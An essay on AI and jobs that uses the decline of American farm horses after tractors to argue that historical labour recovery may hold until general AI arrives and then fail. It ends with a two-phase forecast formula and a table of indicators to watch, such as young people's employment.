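Railways replaced horses on long journeys, but they brought far more goods to each station, and horses had to haul them from there. Between 1870 and 1890 the number of teamsters, who drove the horses, tripled from about 120,000 to 368,000, according to a history on Microsoft's blog. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay that also covers England, finds that the number of horses per person held steady or rose over the six centuries before 1900, so anyone who predicted during that time that technology would make horses useless was wrong.

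By 1910 the number of farm horses and mules had risen at seven censuses in a row, despite the railway, the telegraph and the steam thresher. An optimist could have used Laplace's formula to estimate an 89% chance of another rise, and the number did rise again by 1920.

By 1920 the number of horses had begun to fall in towns, where motor vehicles arrived first. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) puts the number of horses off farms at 3.2 million in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920. The total number of horses and mules, on and off farms, was slightly lower in 1920 than in 1910.

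The number of horses and mules on farms fell slowly at first. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that it fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940, by 46% in the 1940s, and by 57% between 1950 and 1958, or about 3%, 6% and 10% a year. Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026). A 1943 study found that a tractor could cut the cost of some field work by up to half compared with mules.

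Even these counts overstate how useful horses were. Of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956, about two-thirds used them on fewer than ten days that year. A census would have counted those animals the same way as the plough teams of 1910.

### How people differ from horses

In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the argument "tractors could do what horses did, therefore horses became obsolete" skips several steps. Tractors had to be able to do each kind of horse work and do it more cheaply, farmers had to be able to afford them, and no new work for horses could appear. In the late 1950s, many small cotton and tobacco farms still kept mules because a tractor would not have paid for itself. As for new work, Albrecht notes that horses had basically one job.

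The most important difference between people and horses is that people can retrain for new occupations, as they have after every past wave of machines. This is a good reason to reject the comparison with horses for AI that does only some tasks, but not once machines can also do the jobs people would retrain for.

Unlike horses, people also buy one another's work, but under general AI this would protect them only as far as customers still preferred work done by humans.

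People also have protections that horses lacked, because they can own assets and vote. Horses depended on owners who kept them for their work, and by 1956 nearly half of the horses and mules leaving American farms went to slaughter for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. People with shares would have an income without a job, and voters could tax the owners of machines to support everyone else. But many Americans own no shares, and Britain's hand-loom weavers, most of whom had no vote, got almost nothing from Parliament.

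These differences make the horse a poor guide to how people would live under general AI, but a better guide to what their work would be worth. The number of horses fell because owners stopped breeding them when their work no longer paid for their feed. The human population would not shrink that way, so the loss would appear as lower wages and fewer hours.

### A pattern that may hold and then fail

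Both sides could be right about different periods. While AI does some tasks and people do the rest, history is a reasonable guide, and the weavers and telephone operators show what to expect. Once AI can do nearly everything, including any new work, the old cases no longer apply. The horse series had the same two phases, and its eighty years of growth alongside railways were not a reliable guide to what would happen once engines could also plough.

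Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, comes close to this position. He defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" something breaks the continuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI better. He doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. According to a footnote in the 2025 guide, the whole thesis might be wrong, and this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the original essay, he and Kapoor write "We do not know" about what comes after the world they describe.

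They also warn that a compromise between their view and that of *AI 2027* can easily contradict itself, because the two sides disagree about what causes change. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement, both sides say they disagree mainly about the next decade. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. A two-phase forecast avoids the contradiction if both phases use the same causal explanation, that workers recover when there is work that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

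A forecaster who accepts two phases has to combine them:

$$P(\text{workers recover}) = (1-g)\,P_{\text{history}} + g\,P_{\text{general}}$$

Here $g$ is the chance that general AI arrives within the period of the forecast. If $g$ is 50% and workers would have a 10% chance of recovering after general AI arrived, both invented numbers, then their overall chance of recovering is 45% when $P_{\text{history}}$ is 80%, the figure from the three large shifts. It is 53% when $P_{\text{history}}$ is 97%, the figure from all 28 decades. Lowering $g$ to 10% while keeping $P_{\text{history}}$ at 80% raises the overall chance from 45% to 73%. Better historical data would therefore settle much less of the disagreement than better evidence about AI.

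### Signs that the pattern is breaking

Several kinds of evidence fit both phases, so they are no help in telling them apart. A big jump in what models can do is one, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. The collapse of a single occupation is another, since that has happened many times before. More useful signs concern what happens to the people and tasks around the machine:

| What to watch | If the historical pattern holds | If it is breaking |
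|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work | Employers hire people for them, often at a premium | AI does them almost from the start |
| Pay for work AI can do | Changes slowly | Falls whenever AI gets cheaper to run |
| Young people shut out of one occupation | Find work in others | Find less work in nearly all of them |
| Occupation groups | Some shrink while others grow | Most shrink together |
| Deciding and checking | Take up more of people's time | Need fewer people each year |

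The census office is too slow to track new kinds of work, so job advertisements would be a better source. If a job title appeared in thousands of advertisements and vanished within two years while the work itself kept growing, that would suggest AI had learned the job. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test AI agents regularly on long, open-ended tasks, which would help show whether AI can also do the work of deciding and checking. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' research papers.

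Young people's employment is the easiest sign to follow, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) track it by age and exposure to AI. It may also be one of the earliest, judging by what happened to horses. In 22 American states with comparable records, the number of registered stallions fell by about 16% between 1921 and 1922, partly because some states had changed their registration rules. Farms still had more than 20 million horses and mules then, and nine-tenths of the horses were at least two years old.
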